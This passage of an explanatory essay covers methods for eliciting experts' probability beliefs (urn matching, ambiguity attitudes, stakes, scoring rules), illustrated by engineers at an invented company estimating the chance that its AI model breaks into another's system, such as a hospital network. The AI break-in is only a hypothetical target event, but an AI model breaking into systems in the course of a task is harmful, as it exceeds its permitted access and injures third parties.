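In the first column, for example, 0.6 × 0.005 + 0.4 × 0.040 = 0.019. The company would probably want to know which of these people it employs, because one of them thinks the chance could reasonably be as high as 4%. But the two answers give two equations with three unknowns, as Abdellaoui and colleagues point out in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, so asking the same questions more carefully won't tell the company which one it has.

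The answers do fix the middle of the interval. If we add m(E) to 1 − m(not E), the terms in α cancel and leave low + high. The midpoint is therefore

[m(E) + 1 − m(not E)] / 2 = (0.019 + 0.026) / 2 = 0.0225

The same calculation gives 2% for both the security specialist and her colleague, and it recovers the 1/3 for black in Ellsberg's urn. This correction is the main reason to repeat the search with a bet on no failure. It assumes that a person is equally averse to ambiguity in both bets, which might not be true of someone who would find a prize for a break-in distasteful.

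### When unlikely events seem less unlikely

The α-maxmin model also predicts that people who usually avoid unknown odds will sometimes seek them. Suppose an urn holds balls of ten colours in an unknown mix. Someone with α = 0.8 who thinks the share of green could be anything from 0 to 1 has a matching probability of 20% for green, compared with the 10% chance green would have if there were equal numbers of each colour. According to Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018), in *Zooming In on Ambiguity Attitudes*, Ellsberg noted in his thesis that his results might reverse for unlikely events.

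A related habit is *insensitivity*, the tendency to treat different unknown chances too much alike. In *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample*, Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2015) describe it as treating likelihoods as fifty-fifty, which gives extreme events too much weight. Earlier studies had found insensitivity in the laboratory, and they confirmed it in a large representative sample. People in the sample who showed more of it were less likely to own shares or a private business.

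A straight line is the simplest way to represent insensitivity:

m = c + s·p

Here p is the person's belief, s is how strongly her matching probability responds to it, and c moves every matching probability up or down. If s = 1 and c = 0, her matching probability equals her belief. If s = 0.8, a rise of ten percentage points in her belief raises her matching probability by only eight points.

The midpoint doesn't correct this. Substituting the line into the formula for the midpoint makes c cancel, but s remains:

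midpoint = s·p + (1 − s)/2

With s = 0.8 and a belief of 0.01, the midpoint is 0.008 + 0.1 = 0.108. An engineer who believes the failure has a 1% chance would appear to believe 10.8%. The facilitator couldn't detect this from her two answers, since a colleague with s = 1 and a belief of 10.8% could give the same ones.

### A correction that uses three events

Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, found a way to measure aversion and insensitivity without knowing what a person believes. The method uses three events, exactly one of which must happen. For the break-in, these could be a first break-in during the first 45 days, a first break-in during the last 45 days, and no break-in. The facilitator finds the matching probability of each event and then of each pair, such as "a break-in in the first 45 days or none".

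The trick is that the unknown beliefs cancel out. The three probabilities add up to 1, so they average 1/3 whatever they are. Each event belongs to two of the three pairs, so the pairs average 2/3. If the straight line holds, the average matching probability for the single events is c + s/3, and for the pairs it is c + 2s/3. Writing m₁ and m₂ for these two averages, the indices are

aversion: b = 1 − m₁ − m₂

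insensitivity: a = 1 − 3(m₂ − m₁)

Someone who is neutral towards ambiguity has a = 0 and b = 0. A positive b means that she dislikes unknown odds in general, and a positive a means that she responds too weakly to differences between them. The line has slope s = 1 − a and intercept c = (a − b)/2.

Suppose that an engineer stops at the following numbers of red balls in 1,000.

| Event | Red balls |
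|---|---|
| Break-in in the first 45 days | 84 |
| Break-in in the last 45 days | 84 |
| No break-in | 872 |
| Break-in at any time | 88 |
| None, or one in the first 45 days | 876 |
| None, or one in the last 45 days | 876 |

The first three answers average 0.3467 and the last three average 0.6133. This gives b = 0.04 and a = 0.2, so s = 0.8 and c = 0.08. Her belief in a break-in at any time is therefore (0.088 − 0.08)/0.8 = 0.01, or 1%, compared with her matching probability of 8.8% and her midpoint of 10.8%.

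Schmidt notes that the insensitivity index doesn't work when there are only two possible outcomes, so a bet on the failure and a bet against it wouldn't be enough to calculate it. In *Belief hedges*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2021) generalise the idea to other sets of events for which people's unknown beliefs cancel out.

In the 2018 experiment, time pressure didn't increase people's aversion to ambiguity, but it did increase their insensitivity. An engineer who answers in a hurry may therefore overstate a small risk, and the facilitator won't detect this by asking for both sides of the bet.

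### Why the correction is weakest for rare failures

The straight line can't be right at zero. Nobody would give up any chance of winning for a bet on an impossible event, so the matching probability of such an event must be zero, but the line puts it at c. The actual relationship must bend or jump somewhere between zero and moderate chances, and the chance of a serious failure probably lies in that region.

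The second engineer shows what can go wrong. Her midpoint was 2.25%. If the company assumed that she had s = 0.8, like her colleague, it would calculate her belief as (0.0225 − 0.1)/0.8, which is about −10%. Even small errors in s matter enormously for her:

| Assumed s | Her belief after correction |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.25% |
| 0.98 | 1.3% |
| 0.96 | 0.26% |

The colleague who gave six answers has a similar problem. If she had stopped at 92 red balls instead of 88 for a break-in at any time, her corrected belief would be 1.7% instead of 1%, and few people could reliably tell an urn with 88 red balls from one with 92.

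Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu studied rare events and advise caution in applying results from moderate chances to them. A bag held tickets marked with numbers from 1 to 200, but the 99 students in the study didn't know how many tickets there were or which numbers appeared. Each student picked six numbers. The researchers used lists of known chances from 0% to 5.5% to find matching probabilities for bets that paid €300 if the ticket drawn carried one particular number, or one of several. Other students started with €300 and could lose it.

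Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu compared each student's answers with one another, so they didn't need to know what the students believed. The matching probability of a set of numbers should equal the sum of the matching probabilities of its parts. Instead, the sum was larger, and the gap was wider for students who stood to lose money. About a third of the students were close to neutral, and the others overweighted rare events to varying degrees. Someone who overweights rare events could lose money steadily, for example by buying an insurance policy in pieces for more than she would pay for the whole.

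So the company shouldn't estimate the total risk by adding matching probabilities for many narrow failures. The engineer above matched each half of the 90 days at 84 red balls, for a total of 168, but she matched the whole period at 88. A company that added the matching probabilities for ten rare causes of a shutdown would count the same exaggeration ten times.

The bias might even run the other way for engineers. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu point to psychology research in which people gave rare events too little weight after learning about them from experience rather than from a description. An engineer who has watched thousands of test runs without a break-in and a colleague who has only read the safety file could therefore start from the same belief about the chance of a break-in, but the engineer could give it too little weight and the colleague too much, so no standard correction would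 suit both.

One way to avoid these distortions is to leave out the urn. In the temperature study, Abdellaoui and colleagues asked students for the temperature at which they would be equally willing to bet on a colder day or a warmer one. Both bets were ambiguous in the same way, so the distortion cancelled and the student had to consider the two sides equally likely. The average answer was 2.6°C for Rotterdam and 0.2°C for New York. This method works well for a quantity that divides into equally likely halves, but it is much harder to apply to a break-in, where nearly all of the probability is on nothing happening.

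### Urns with partly known contents

In *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, Abdellaoui and colleagues add ambiguity to the urn rather than trying to remove it from the bet on the event. The participant knows only the minimum number of red balls and the minimum number of blue balls in the urn. The rest could be either colour.

The facilitator looks for an urn that satisfies two conditions. The participant must be indifferent between betting on the event and betting on red, and also between betting against the event and betting on blue. Write r for the smallest possible share of red balls and R for the largest. The first condition gives

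α·r + (1 − α)·R = α·low + (1 − α)·high

After we subtract each side from 1, the second gives

α·R + (1 − α)·r = α·high + (1 − α)·low

Adding the equations gives r + R = low + high, so the urn has the same midpoint as her probability interval. Subtracting the first from the second gives

(2α − 1)(R − r) = (2α − 1)(high − low)

If α is not one half, we can divide by 2α − 1, which shows that the urn's range must also be as wide as her interval. So r = low and R = high for any such α.

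This would distinguish the two engineers who both stopped at 19 and 974. The unsure engineer, with an interval of 0.5% to 4%, would match the failure to an urn of 1,000 balls, with 5 known to be red, 960 known to be blue and 35 unknown. The engineer who was fairly sure but disliked ambiguity would choose an urn with about 9 unknown balls.

The researchers tried the method on 233 students in three experiments. In one, 101 students bet on the colour of a chip from a bag after seeing the results of 4, 20 or 100 earlier draws. In another, 80 students in Paris bet on winter temperatures there and in Sydney. In the third, 52 business students bet on other candidates' marks in two entrance exams they had also sat.

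The intervals were mostly sensible. When half of the earlier draws had been green, the median width fell from 64 percentage points after 4 draws to 10 points after 100. In 80% of cases, the interval contained the probability that a standard statistical calculation gives from the same draws. Students gave wider intervals for the exam with less predictable marking. They also tended to give wider intervals for Sydney than for Paris, but that difference was too small to rule out chance.

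Only three of the 233 students had an average interval width of zero, meaning a single probability for each event. If engineers are similar, they will usually have a range in mind that a single matching probability doesn't show. The median α was 0.80, so the typical student gave the worse end of the interval four times the weight of the better end.

These results also bear on the three-event correction. In the α-maxmin model, the straight line holds if a person's interval has the same width for every event. The engineer who seemed to believe 1% would then have an interval from 0.8% to 20.8%, and with α = 0.6 she would give the same six answers. So her insensitivity could be a distortion of a belief of 1%, or a sign that she seriously considers a chance of 20%. Baillon and colleagues accept both readings and describe their second index as measuring insensitivity or perceived ambiguity. Abdellaoui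 and colleagues found that widths differed between events in the exam experiment, which contradicts the equal-width assumption, but they found no clear difference in the temperature experiment. For the Paris temperatures, the two approaches gave almost the same α.

The partly known urns have their own limits. Students could give their answers only to the nearest percentage point, which is far too coarse for an interval of 0.5% to 4%. A larger urn would solve this in principle, but it would lengthen a search that already involved up to 24 choices for each event. Students could also, in theory, profit from a false answer by choosing an interval that leads to better bets. The researchers looked for the pattern this would produce, and only one student showed it for more than half of the events.

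A more serious problem is that α cancels only if it is the same for the event and the urn. The researchers defend this assumption by arguing that α reflects a taste, which people should carry from one bet to another. Heath and Tversky's finding gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose the unsure engineer has an α of 0.6 when she bets on her own field but 0.9 when she bets on coloured balls. She would choose an urn with an interval of 1.8% to 2.7%, which would have the right midpoint but make the company think her four times as sure as she is.

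Schmidt's mixing bets are another way to detect an interval. The participant divides lottery tickets between the event and its opposite at various odds. Someone with a single probability has a reason to split her tickets at only one set of odds, while someone who dislikes ambiguity may split them at several to hedge. The odds at which she hedges correspond to probabilities inside her interval. If she splits at odds corresponding to 1%, 2% and 3%, her interval covers at least that range, but it may be wider. The method gives no information about the interval of someone who likes ambiguity.

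### Describing AI risk without a single probability

If most people's beliefs are ranges, a company could stop asking for single probabilities. Lohn (2026) argues for looking beyond them in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. In his view, most of the uncertainty about catastrophic AI risk comes from ignorance rather than randomness, and a single probability hides the difference.

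Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so what Lohn calls the "Belief" in a star is 1/6. "Belief" here means the strength of the evidence in favour, not a subjective probability. Up to four sides could have a star, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. Someone who asks for a probability may get the answer 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

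Lohn suggests recording three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. He calculates a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. An expert who gives a catastrophe a 25% chance could therefore mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or she could mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 because she has almost no evidence either way.

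Lohn applies this to two groups of forecasters who gave AI-caused extinction probabilities of 0.1% and 25%. Mathematically, both groups could have the same Belief of 0.0005. They would then agree on the strength of the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much is unknown. Lohn doesn't claim they thought this, since nobody had asked them. He therefore wants forecasters to be asked two more questions, one about the evidence that a risk will materialise and one about the evidence that it won't.

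The extra questions would help with the break-in too. The company's records should distinguish an engineer who says 2% because she has studied the safeguards from one who says 2% because she has no idea. But the three numbers still require judgement. Suppose we treat the unsure engineer's range of 0.5% to 4% as her Belief and Plausibility, although Lohn warns that they aren't always the bounds of a probability. Her numbers are then 0.005 for failure, 0.96 against it and 0.035 undecided, and his formula gives a probability of about 0.52%. The midpoint of the same range is 2.25%, more than four times as high, because it counts half of the undecided share towards failure, while the formula leaves that share out.

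The result of combining people's answers is just as sensitive to such choices. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, it is about 4% under one common rule and 3% under another. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce strange results, and that his measures may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities too.

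The main reply to Lohn is that somebody still has to decide whether to release the model. Ellsberg imagined a defender of Savage impatiently telling people who keep worrying about their best estimate, "don't fiddle around with it, use it". The cautious person in the dialogue answers that he would back his estimate "if we were betting with pennies", but wants to know more when the stakes are high.

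Whether the company needs a single number depends on where the range falls. Suppose a delay would cost $3 million and prevent a break-in that would cost $100 million. Delay is worthwhile, on average, if the chance of a break-in is above 3%. With a range of 1.8% to 2.7%, the company can release the model without choosing a number. With a range of 0.5% to 4%, it has to choose one. Giving both ends equal weight produces 2.25% and favours release, but giving the high end four times the weight of the low end produces 3.3% and favours delay.

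The weight the company gives to the high end of the engineer's range expresses how cautious it wants to be. The company can't get this weight from her answers, because they reflect her attitude to ambiguity about a $1,000 prize, and a dislike of unknown odds lowers her matching probability for the failure. The company should remove the effect of her attitude from her answers as far as it can, then state the weight it has chosen.

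## When the respondent has a stake in the outcome

The other doubtful assumption behind matching is that the prize is worth the same to the engineer whether or not the model breaks into someone's system. Economists call it *state-dependent utility* when a prize's value to a person depends on whether the target event occurs.

### What staff stand to gain or lose

Shares are the easiest stake to document. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion at that price, or about $44 million each. Holdings varied widely, and *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and 600 early ones more than $100 million.

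Most of this wealth stays tied to the company for some time. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day, and another 35% after the company's 2026 earnings. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day. They closed at $88.30 on the second, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Employees held roughly 2.9 billion options and other share awards, so the fall cost them an average of nearly $5 million each on paper.

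Staff may also fear for their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three researchers who had regularly posted about AI safety. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). The dismissals don't show that OpenAI punishes pessimism, but a colleague asked to estimate the chance of a failure might still worry that it does.

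Reputation can matter even when no job is at risk. In an experiment in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* (Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli, 2020), people judged whether they had beaten the average score on a quiz. Those who had to say their answer aloud in front of others rated themselves higher than those who only typed it. An engineer may also want a model released because she has spent a year on it, or dread its release because she thinks it is dangerous.

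Finally, some staff can influence the event they are betting on. The people who build the safeguards can strengthen them or leave a gap, and the people who read the logs can overlook a break-in. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, writes that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The invented company's outside panel makes concealment harder only if it receives complete logs.

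### How a stake changes the answer

We can find the size of the distortion by repeating the earlier derivation with two values for the prize. Write v₁ for what the $1,000 adds to the engineer's utility if the failure occurs, and v₀ for what it adds if the failure doesn't occur. As before, p is her belief and m is the share of red balls. The bet on the failure pays only if the failure occurs, while the urn pays with chance m in either case:

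Bet on the failure: p·v₁

Bet on the urn: m·[p·v₁ + (1 − p)·v₀]

At the point of indifference these are equal. Collecting the terms in v₁ gives (1 − m)·p·v₁ = m·(1 − p)·v₀, and dividing gives

m/(1 − m) = p/(1 − p) × v₁/v₀

So her matching odds equal the odds she assigns to a failure, multiplied by the ratio of the prize's value after a failure to its value otherwise. If that ratio is 1, m = p as before.

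Suppose she believes the failure has a 2% chance, or odds of 1 to 49. (All figures for the invented company are illustrative.) If the prize would be worth twice as much to her after a failure, her matching odds are 2 to 49, and her matching probability is 2/51, or 0.039. If it would be worth half as much, her matching odds are 1 to 98, and her matching probability is 1/99, or 0.010. She would stop at 39 red balls in the first case and 10 in the second, though her belief is the same in both.

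The ratio depends on how much she would value an extra $1,000, which is different from how bad the failure would be for her. Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to her whenever her wealth doubles. If a break-in cut the value of her shares by 10% and she owned nothing else, the ratio would be 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and she would stop at 22 red balls instead of 20, a small distortion for someone who might have lost millions. A junior colleague who expected to lose half of much smaller savings would have a ratio of 2. Disgust lowers the ratio, so someone who would hate to receive money after a hospital had suffered a break-in has a ratio below 1.

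An experiment in Burkina Faso shows that financial stakes can change people's answers even when they could calculate the right ones. In *Eliciting Beliefs*, Armantier and Treich (2010) asked 301 people to judge the chances of various rolls of two ten-sided dice. They paid most of them using a scoring rule, a formula that bases payment on the stated probability and whether the event occurs. In the groups with a stake, the rule paid at most 4,000 francs, and participants also received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event occurred. People with a bonus reported significantly lower probabilities than people without one. Theory predicts this for people who dislike risk, because someone who already gains if the event occurs has more use for money if it doesn't. Engineers with shares would instead lose money if a failure occurred, so they might overstate its chance. The effect may be larger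 or smaller with matching, which always offers the same prize.

### Why more bets can't recover the belief

The facilitator can't find the ratio by offering the engineer more bets, because her belief and the value of the prize affect her choices only through their product. As long as the prize stays at $1,000, these four engineers would make the same choices between all bets on the failure, on no failure and on the urn.

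| Belief in a failure | Value of prize after a failure, relative to no failure | Matching probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.04 | 0.039 |
| 2% | 2 | 0.039 |
| 3.9% | 1 | 0.039 |
| 7.5% | 0.5 | 0.039 |

Changing the prize doesn't help in general. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, explains that even if we observed every choice a person would make between ordinary bets, we could find utilities that make any belief between 0 and 1 fit those choices. For example, if we double the belief, we can halve the utility of every outcome that follows a failure and adjust the utilities of the other outcomes to match. Tsakas cites a 1995 paper by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities*.

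This difficulty is already present in Savage's theory. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, argues that definitions of probability based on choices depend on a tacit convention, not implied by the axioms, that the utility function is the same in every state. A person could therefore satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still have beliefs that differ from the probabilities Savage would calculate from her choices.

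*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) reprints an analysis that Kadane and Robert Winkler published in 1988. Matching assumes that the respondent has no stake in the event beyond the lottery prize, which the analysis calls the "no-stakes condition". When this holds, a choice between lotteries reveals the respondent's belief even if they dislike financial risk, but it may not if they have other stakes.

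Betting on both sides doesn't reveal the problem either. The engineer with a 2% belief and a ratio of 2 stops at 39 red balls for the failure and 961 for no failure. The two numbers add up to 1,000, so she looks like someone with a belief of 3.9% and no dislike of unknown odds. Taking the midpoint of the two answers corrects for a dislike of unknown odds but not for this distortion.

### When people like betting on themselves

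People may also care about what a bet is on, apart from what the money is worth to them. Psychologists have found that people prefer bets on their own performance to equally likely bets on a random device, and many psychologists attribute this to a desire for control. It resembles the preference for familiar fields that Heath and Tversky found. Benoît and colleagues measured how much the preference for betting on one's own performance inflates matching probabilities.

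The participants were 310 undergraduates in Amsterdam and 300 people in Munich. They watched ten strings of numbers flash up on a screen and tried to reproduce each one. They then saw sample questions for a logic quiz and estimated their chance of scoring in the top half.

One group used ordinary matching, in which the alternative to betting on their quiz score was a random draw. The other group chose between their quiz score and a bet that also required them to have reproduced a randomly chosen string correctly. The researchers adjusted this second bet so that its ticket was as likely to pay as one won through the quiz score, which gave a 30% chance of €20. For someone who had reproduced 60% of the strings, the second bet's ticket paid half the time if the chosen string was a correct one, so the overall chance was 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. This adjustment was impossible for the 12% of participants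 who had reproduced fewer than three strings, so the researchers excluded them from the analysis.

Participants' average reported confidence was 64.21% with ordinary matching and 54.54% when both bets depended on their own skill. The two groups should have given similar answers if only money mattered, so people using ordinary matching had inflated their reported confidence by about 18% to get more bets that they controlled. A well-calibrated group would have averaged 50%, so ordinary matching seemed to show overconfidence of about 14 percentage points. At least 68% of that came from motives other than money.

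In a second experiment, the researchers found that people like betting that they have done well but dislike betting that they have done badly. For an engineer who built the safeguards, a bet on "no failure" is a bet that she has done well, so she would like that bet and dislike the bet on failure. She would then stop at too few red balls for failure and too many for no failure. Both errors would make the model look safer than she believes it is, so taking the midpoint wouldn't correct them. A tester who has warned that the model is dangerous might lean the other way, since a break-in would prove her right.

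The 18% figure can't be applied directly to her. If she believed there was a 98% chance of no failure, raising that by 18% would give more than 100%. The participants were also judging their own scores on a short quiz, at chances not far from one half, whereas a team builds the safeguards and can keep improving them during the 90 days. The likely direction of the bias is useful to know, but its size among engineers is unknown.

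A company could copy the second group's design. If an engineer has correctly classified 90 of 100 test logs, the facilitator could replace the urn with a bet that pays only if a randomly chosen log is one she got right, and adjust the chances as the researchers did. She would then be betting on her own skill either way. But this would make the choices harder to understand and wouldn't remove the effect of her shares.

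### Which remedies help

Tsakas gives up on finding the belief itself and looks for the direction of the error. His test adds one question after the matching exercise, and it needs an action that everyone agrees would change the chance of the event. Suppose the company could pay an outside firm for some extra monitoring, which would make a break-in less likely. The facilitator offers the engineer two coin tosses:

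| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First option | No prize, no extra monitoring | Prize and extra monitoring |
| Second option | Prize, no extra monitoring | No prize, extra monitoring |

Each option gives her a 50% chance of the prize and a 50% chance of the monitoring, so her choice can't affect the risk. The options differ only in whether she gets the prize when a break-in is more likely or less likely. If money is worth more to her after a break-in, she should pick the second option, and her matching probability is higher than her belief. If money is worth less to her then, she should pick the first, and her matching probability is lower than her belief. If she has no preference, her matching probability equals her belief.

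The theorem is elegant, but the choice may be too close for her to make reliably. Suppose the monitoring would cut the chance of a break-in from 2% to 1%, and the prize would be worth twice as much to her after a break-in. The options then differ by about ½ × 0.01 × $1,000 = $5. The test also requires an action that doesn't affect her directly, but extra monitoring might expose her mistakes. The company would have to be willing to let a coin decide whether it adopts a safety measure, which is defensible only if it wouldn't otherwise buy that measure. Since neither option is a bet on the safeguards, the test can't detect whether she likes betting on herself.

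In the economist Robin Hanson's remedy, participants play an insurance game before anyone has relevant information. If they reach an equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only her own choice, they will later act as if a lottery ticket were worth the same whether or not the event occurs, and as if they had all started from the same known probability. The organisers can then reward predictions with tickets. Each prediction gives the probability that someone with the common starting point would reach after learning what the participant knows, which may differ from her own belief.

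The odds formula shows why it can help to have answers from before and after the safety tests. Suppose an engineer stops at 39 red balls before she sees the tests and at 20 afterwards. If her stake hasn't changed, the value ratio cancels when we divide one set of odds by the other, and we learn that the tests halved her odds of a failure. To turn that into a probability, the company would need to know her starting probability. Hanson's game assumes a known common starting point, but there isn't an obvious one for a new AI model. The engineers who helped build it also had relevant information long before anyone could organise a game.

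The simpler idea of making the prize smaller doesn't work. Kadane and Winkler's analysis shows that tiny payments can make reports under other methods more truthful only if the person has no other stake. Armantier and Treich likewise reject the common belief that small payments always lead to truthful reports. Take an engineer whose savings would fall from $200,000 to $100,000 after a failure and who, as before, values a gain by its size relative to her wealth. Whether the prize was $10 or $1,000, it would be worth about twice as much to her after a failure as it would be without one.

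Larger prizes reduce the ratio, since a big enough prize matters more than what she already has. Karni's *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (1999) bases a design on this idea. Tsakas objects that the design's estimate approaches the true belief only as payments grow without limit, so the organisers must either spend enormous sums or ask about hypothetical ones. For the engineer above, a $1 million prize would still leave a ratio of 1.34, and a $100 million prize a ratio of 1.11.

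Asking some people who own no shares, such as outside evaluators, would be more practical. They may know less about the safeguards, and they have stakes of their own if they depend on the company for contracts or have publicly predicted trouble. Still, a large gap between their answers and the staff's would be a useful warning, though a difference in knowledge could also explain it.

Anonymous answers would reduce the fear of a manager's reaction and rule out selective follow-up messages like those in the 16-person survey. The experiment with spoken answers suggests that anonymity could matter, although Benoît and colleagues mention earlier work in which making a task seem more important didn't change how people rated themselves. An outside firm could hold the names and pay the prizes. In a small team, however, an engineer's written reasons may identify her. Anonymity also doesn't remove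 the financial stake her shares give her.

### Paying someone when the model fails

A prize for a safety failure gives respondents a reason to cause one, and some of them are able to. Economists call this *moral hazard*. It also undermines the measurement, because most work on these methods, including Armantier and Treich's, assumes that the respondent can't affect the event. An engineer who thought the chance of a failure was 2% would no longer think so after deciding to leave a gap in the safeguards.

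The payment scheme described earlier gives an engineer little incentive to cause a failure. An honest engineer wins the $1,000 about half the time, usually from an urn. A saboteur could say that she prefers the bet on the failure to every urn and then cause a break-in, which would win her the $1,000 for certain. She would gain about $500, which is very little for a serious crime that might also ruin the value of her shares. The temptation would be much greater under the stronger incentive considered for rare failures, which offers a $50,000 prize with urns from 0 to 2%. An honest engineer with a 2% belief would hold the bet on the failure whatever the draw and expect about $1,000, so she would gain about $49,000 by causing the failure.

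A prize for "no failure" again tempts the respondent to keep quiet about a break-in. An engineer who gives "no failure" a 98% chance will hold the bet on it 98% of the time, so she loses $980 on average if a break-in becomes known. Her shares may already give her a far stronger reason to keep quiet, since a 1% fall in the share price would cost the average Anthropic employee about $440,000.

Even if nobody misbehaves, an employee might collect $1,000 because a model broke into a hospital's network, which the hospital would reasonably find offensive. The company could donate the prize to a charity of the employee's choice. That would look better, and the value of the prize would depend less on what happened to her finances. But she might care less about winning it, and could still dislike a donation that depended on harm to someone else.

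A sensible arrangement would be to pay only for "no failure", send copies of the logs directly to the panel, and close the paid bets to anyone who can alter the logs. The company could still ask everyone about the failure itself and record those answers as hypothetical.

### Answers meant to change the decision

So far, the engineer has told the truth about which bet she prefers, even if her preference is a poor guide to her belief. She might also lie to speed up or stop the release. This is a different problem, because she knowingly accepts a worse bet in exchange for influence.

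That influence costs her very little. By the earlier calculation, a false answer costs her an average of half the square of the error, multiplied by the prize. If she believes the chance of a failure is 4% but says 1%, she loses an average of 45 cents on a $1,000 prize. Suppose she also owns $44 million in shares, expects a delay to reduce their value by 1%, and thinks her low answer makes a delay one percentage point less likely. She then expects the lie to save her an average of $4,400, and the company would have to offer a prize of nearly $10 million to outweigh that.

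In the model that Benoît and colleagues use, any benefit a person gets from the report itself, such as looking skilful, directly shifts the answer. For example, if an engineer who believes the chance of failure is 2% gained just 20 cents for every percentage point she took off her answer, her best answer would be zero.

A stake in the outcome can also lead a respondent to overstate the risk. An engineer who thinks the release could kill people may say 30% when she believes 3%. She would lose about $36 on average, which she might consider a very cheap way to save lives. Raising the prize is unlikely to change her answer.

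The company can't rely on consistency checks to catch either engineer. An engineer who plans to say 1% can also stop at 990 red balls for no failure, so that her two answers agree. Tsakas's question won't catch her either, because it concerns what money is worth to her after a failure, and that may not have changed.

Weakening the connection between any one answer and the release would help more. The company can avoid telling respondents what level of risk would cause a delay, and can ask enough people that one person's answer rarely decides whether the release goes ahead. An engineer who doesn't know whether 3% or 0.3% would delay the release can't tell how much she needs to misstate her estimate, though she will still know whether a higher or lower number suits her.

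## How matching compares with asking outright and with scoring rules

Matching takes a facilitator, an urn, an outside panel and several thousand dollars in prizes. A company could instead just ask each engineer for the chance of a break-in as a percentage, or also pay her according to how close her answer comes to what happens. Researchers have compared all three approaches, mostly in laboratories, and matching hasn't clearly done better than the other two.

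### Asking for a percentage

Asking outright takes seconds and costs nothing. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha, 2021), a review of ways to measure beliefs, lists the usual objections. People may put little effort into the answer, pick a convenient number such as 0, 50 or 100, or say whatever makes them look good or justifies what they have already done.

But asking outright avoids some problems that come with a bet. An engineer who dislikes unknown odds will accept fewer red balls, though her dislike gives her no reason to misstate a percentage. Asking outright also involves no prize that could be worth more or less to her after a failure, and nobody pays her when a hospital suffers a break-in. Her shares and reputation can still tempt her to distort her answer.

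### Paying by a scoring rule

The most popular scoring rule, the quadratic rule, goes back to a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier on checking weather forecasts. Write r for the probability the engineer states. With a top payment of $1,000, she receives

If the failure occurs: 1,000 − 1,000(1 − r)²

If it doesn't: 1,000 − 1,000r²

Suppose she believes the failure has a 2% chance. (All figures for the invented company are illustrative.)

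| Stated chance | Payment after a failure | Payment after no failure | Average, by her own belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1,000 | $980.00 |
| 2% | $39.60 | $999.60 | $980.40 |
| 10% | $190 | $990 | $974.00 |
| 50% | $750 | $750 | $750.00 |

She earns the most on average by reporting her true belief. If her belief is p and her answer is r, her average payment is 1,000 − 1,000[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²]. The bracketed part equals p(1 − p) + (r − p)². Only the second term depends on her answer, and it is smallest when r = p. A false answer therefore costs her 1,000(r − p)² on average, twice what it would cost under matching with a $1,000 prize. But the average payment is also about twice as large, so the incentive per dollar the company spends is roughly the same.

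The quadratic rule has a serious flaw that matching doesn't. The rule pays in money, so an engineer who dislikes financial risk will give up a little in the likely case to gain a lot in the unlikely one. If she values the payment by its square root, her best answer is about 5.7%, nearly three times her belief.

The lottery-ticket version of the rule, which economists call the *binarized scoring rule*, fixes this by turning the dollar amounts into chances of winning one fixed prize. An engineer who states 2% gets a 3.96% chance of winning $1,000 if the failure occurs and a 99.96% chance if it doesn't. Anyone who wants the best overall chance of winning should state the probability she believes, however she feels about risk.

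If the prize is worth twice as much to her after a failure, her best answer under the lottery-ticket rule is 3.9%, the same as with an urn. A dislike of unknown odds, though, lowers the answer with matching and raises it under the lottery-ticket rule. Suppose the second engineer was nearly neutral but unsure, with a probability interval of 0.5% to 4% and a weight of 0.6 on the worse end. With matching, the worse end for her bet is 0.5%, and she stops at 19 red balls. Under the lottery-ticket rule, a low answer pays off when nothing goes wrong, so the worse end is 4%, and her best answer is 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 0.5% = 2.6%. For a company worried about false reassurance, an answer that is too high is less dangerous than one that is too low.

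### Experiments on unpaid and paid answers

*Belief elicitation* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015) makes the broadest comparison, testing a plain question against five paid methods, including matching and the quadratic rule. Participants played a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Proposers judged the chance that the other player would accept each of six possible splits, and responders judged the chance that each had been proposed.

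The unpaid answers were as accurate as the paid ones. They were also as additive, meaning that the chances people gave for an event and for its opposite came just as close to adding up to 100%. Paid answers better predicted what each person would do in the game, but Charness and colleagues point out that even these explained only around 30% of choices. They also report no systematic differences among the paid methods.

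Paying people for accuracy doesn't necessarily make them work harder either. In a 2001 experiment by Joep Sonnemans and Theo Offerman, which the review describes, people guessed how much of a hidden wheel was blue and could watch up to 20 spins first. The group paid by the quadratic rule gave almost the same answers on average as the group paid nothing for accuracy, and didn't ask for more spins.

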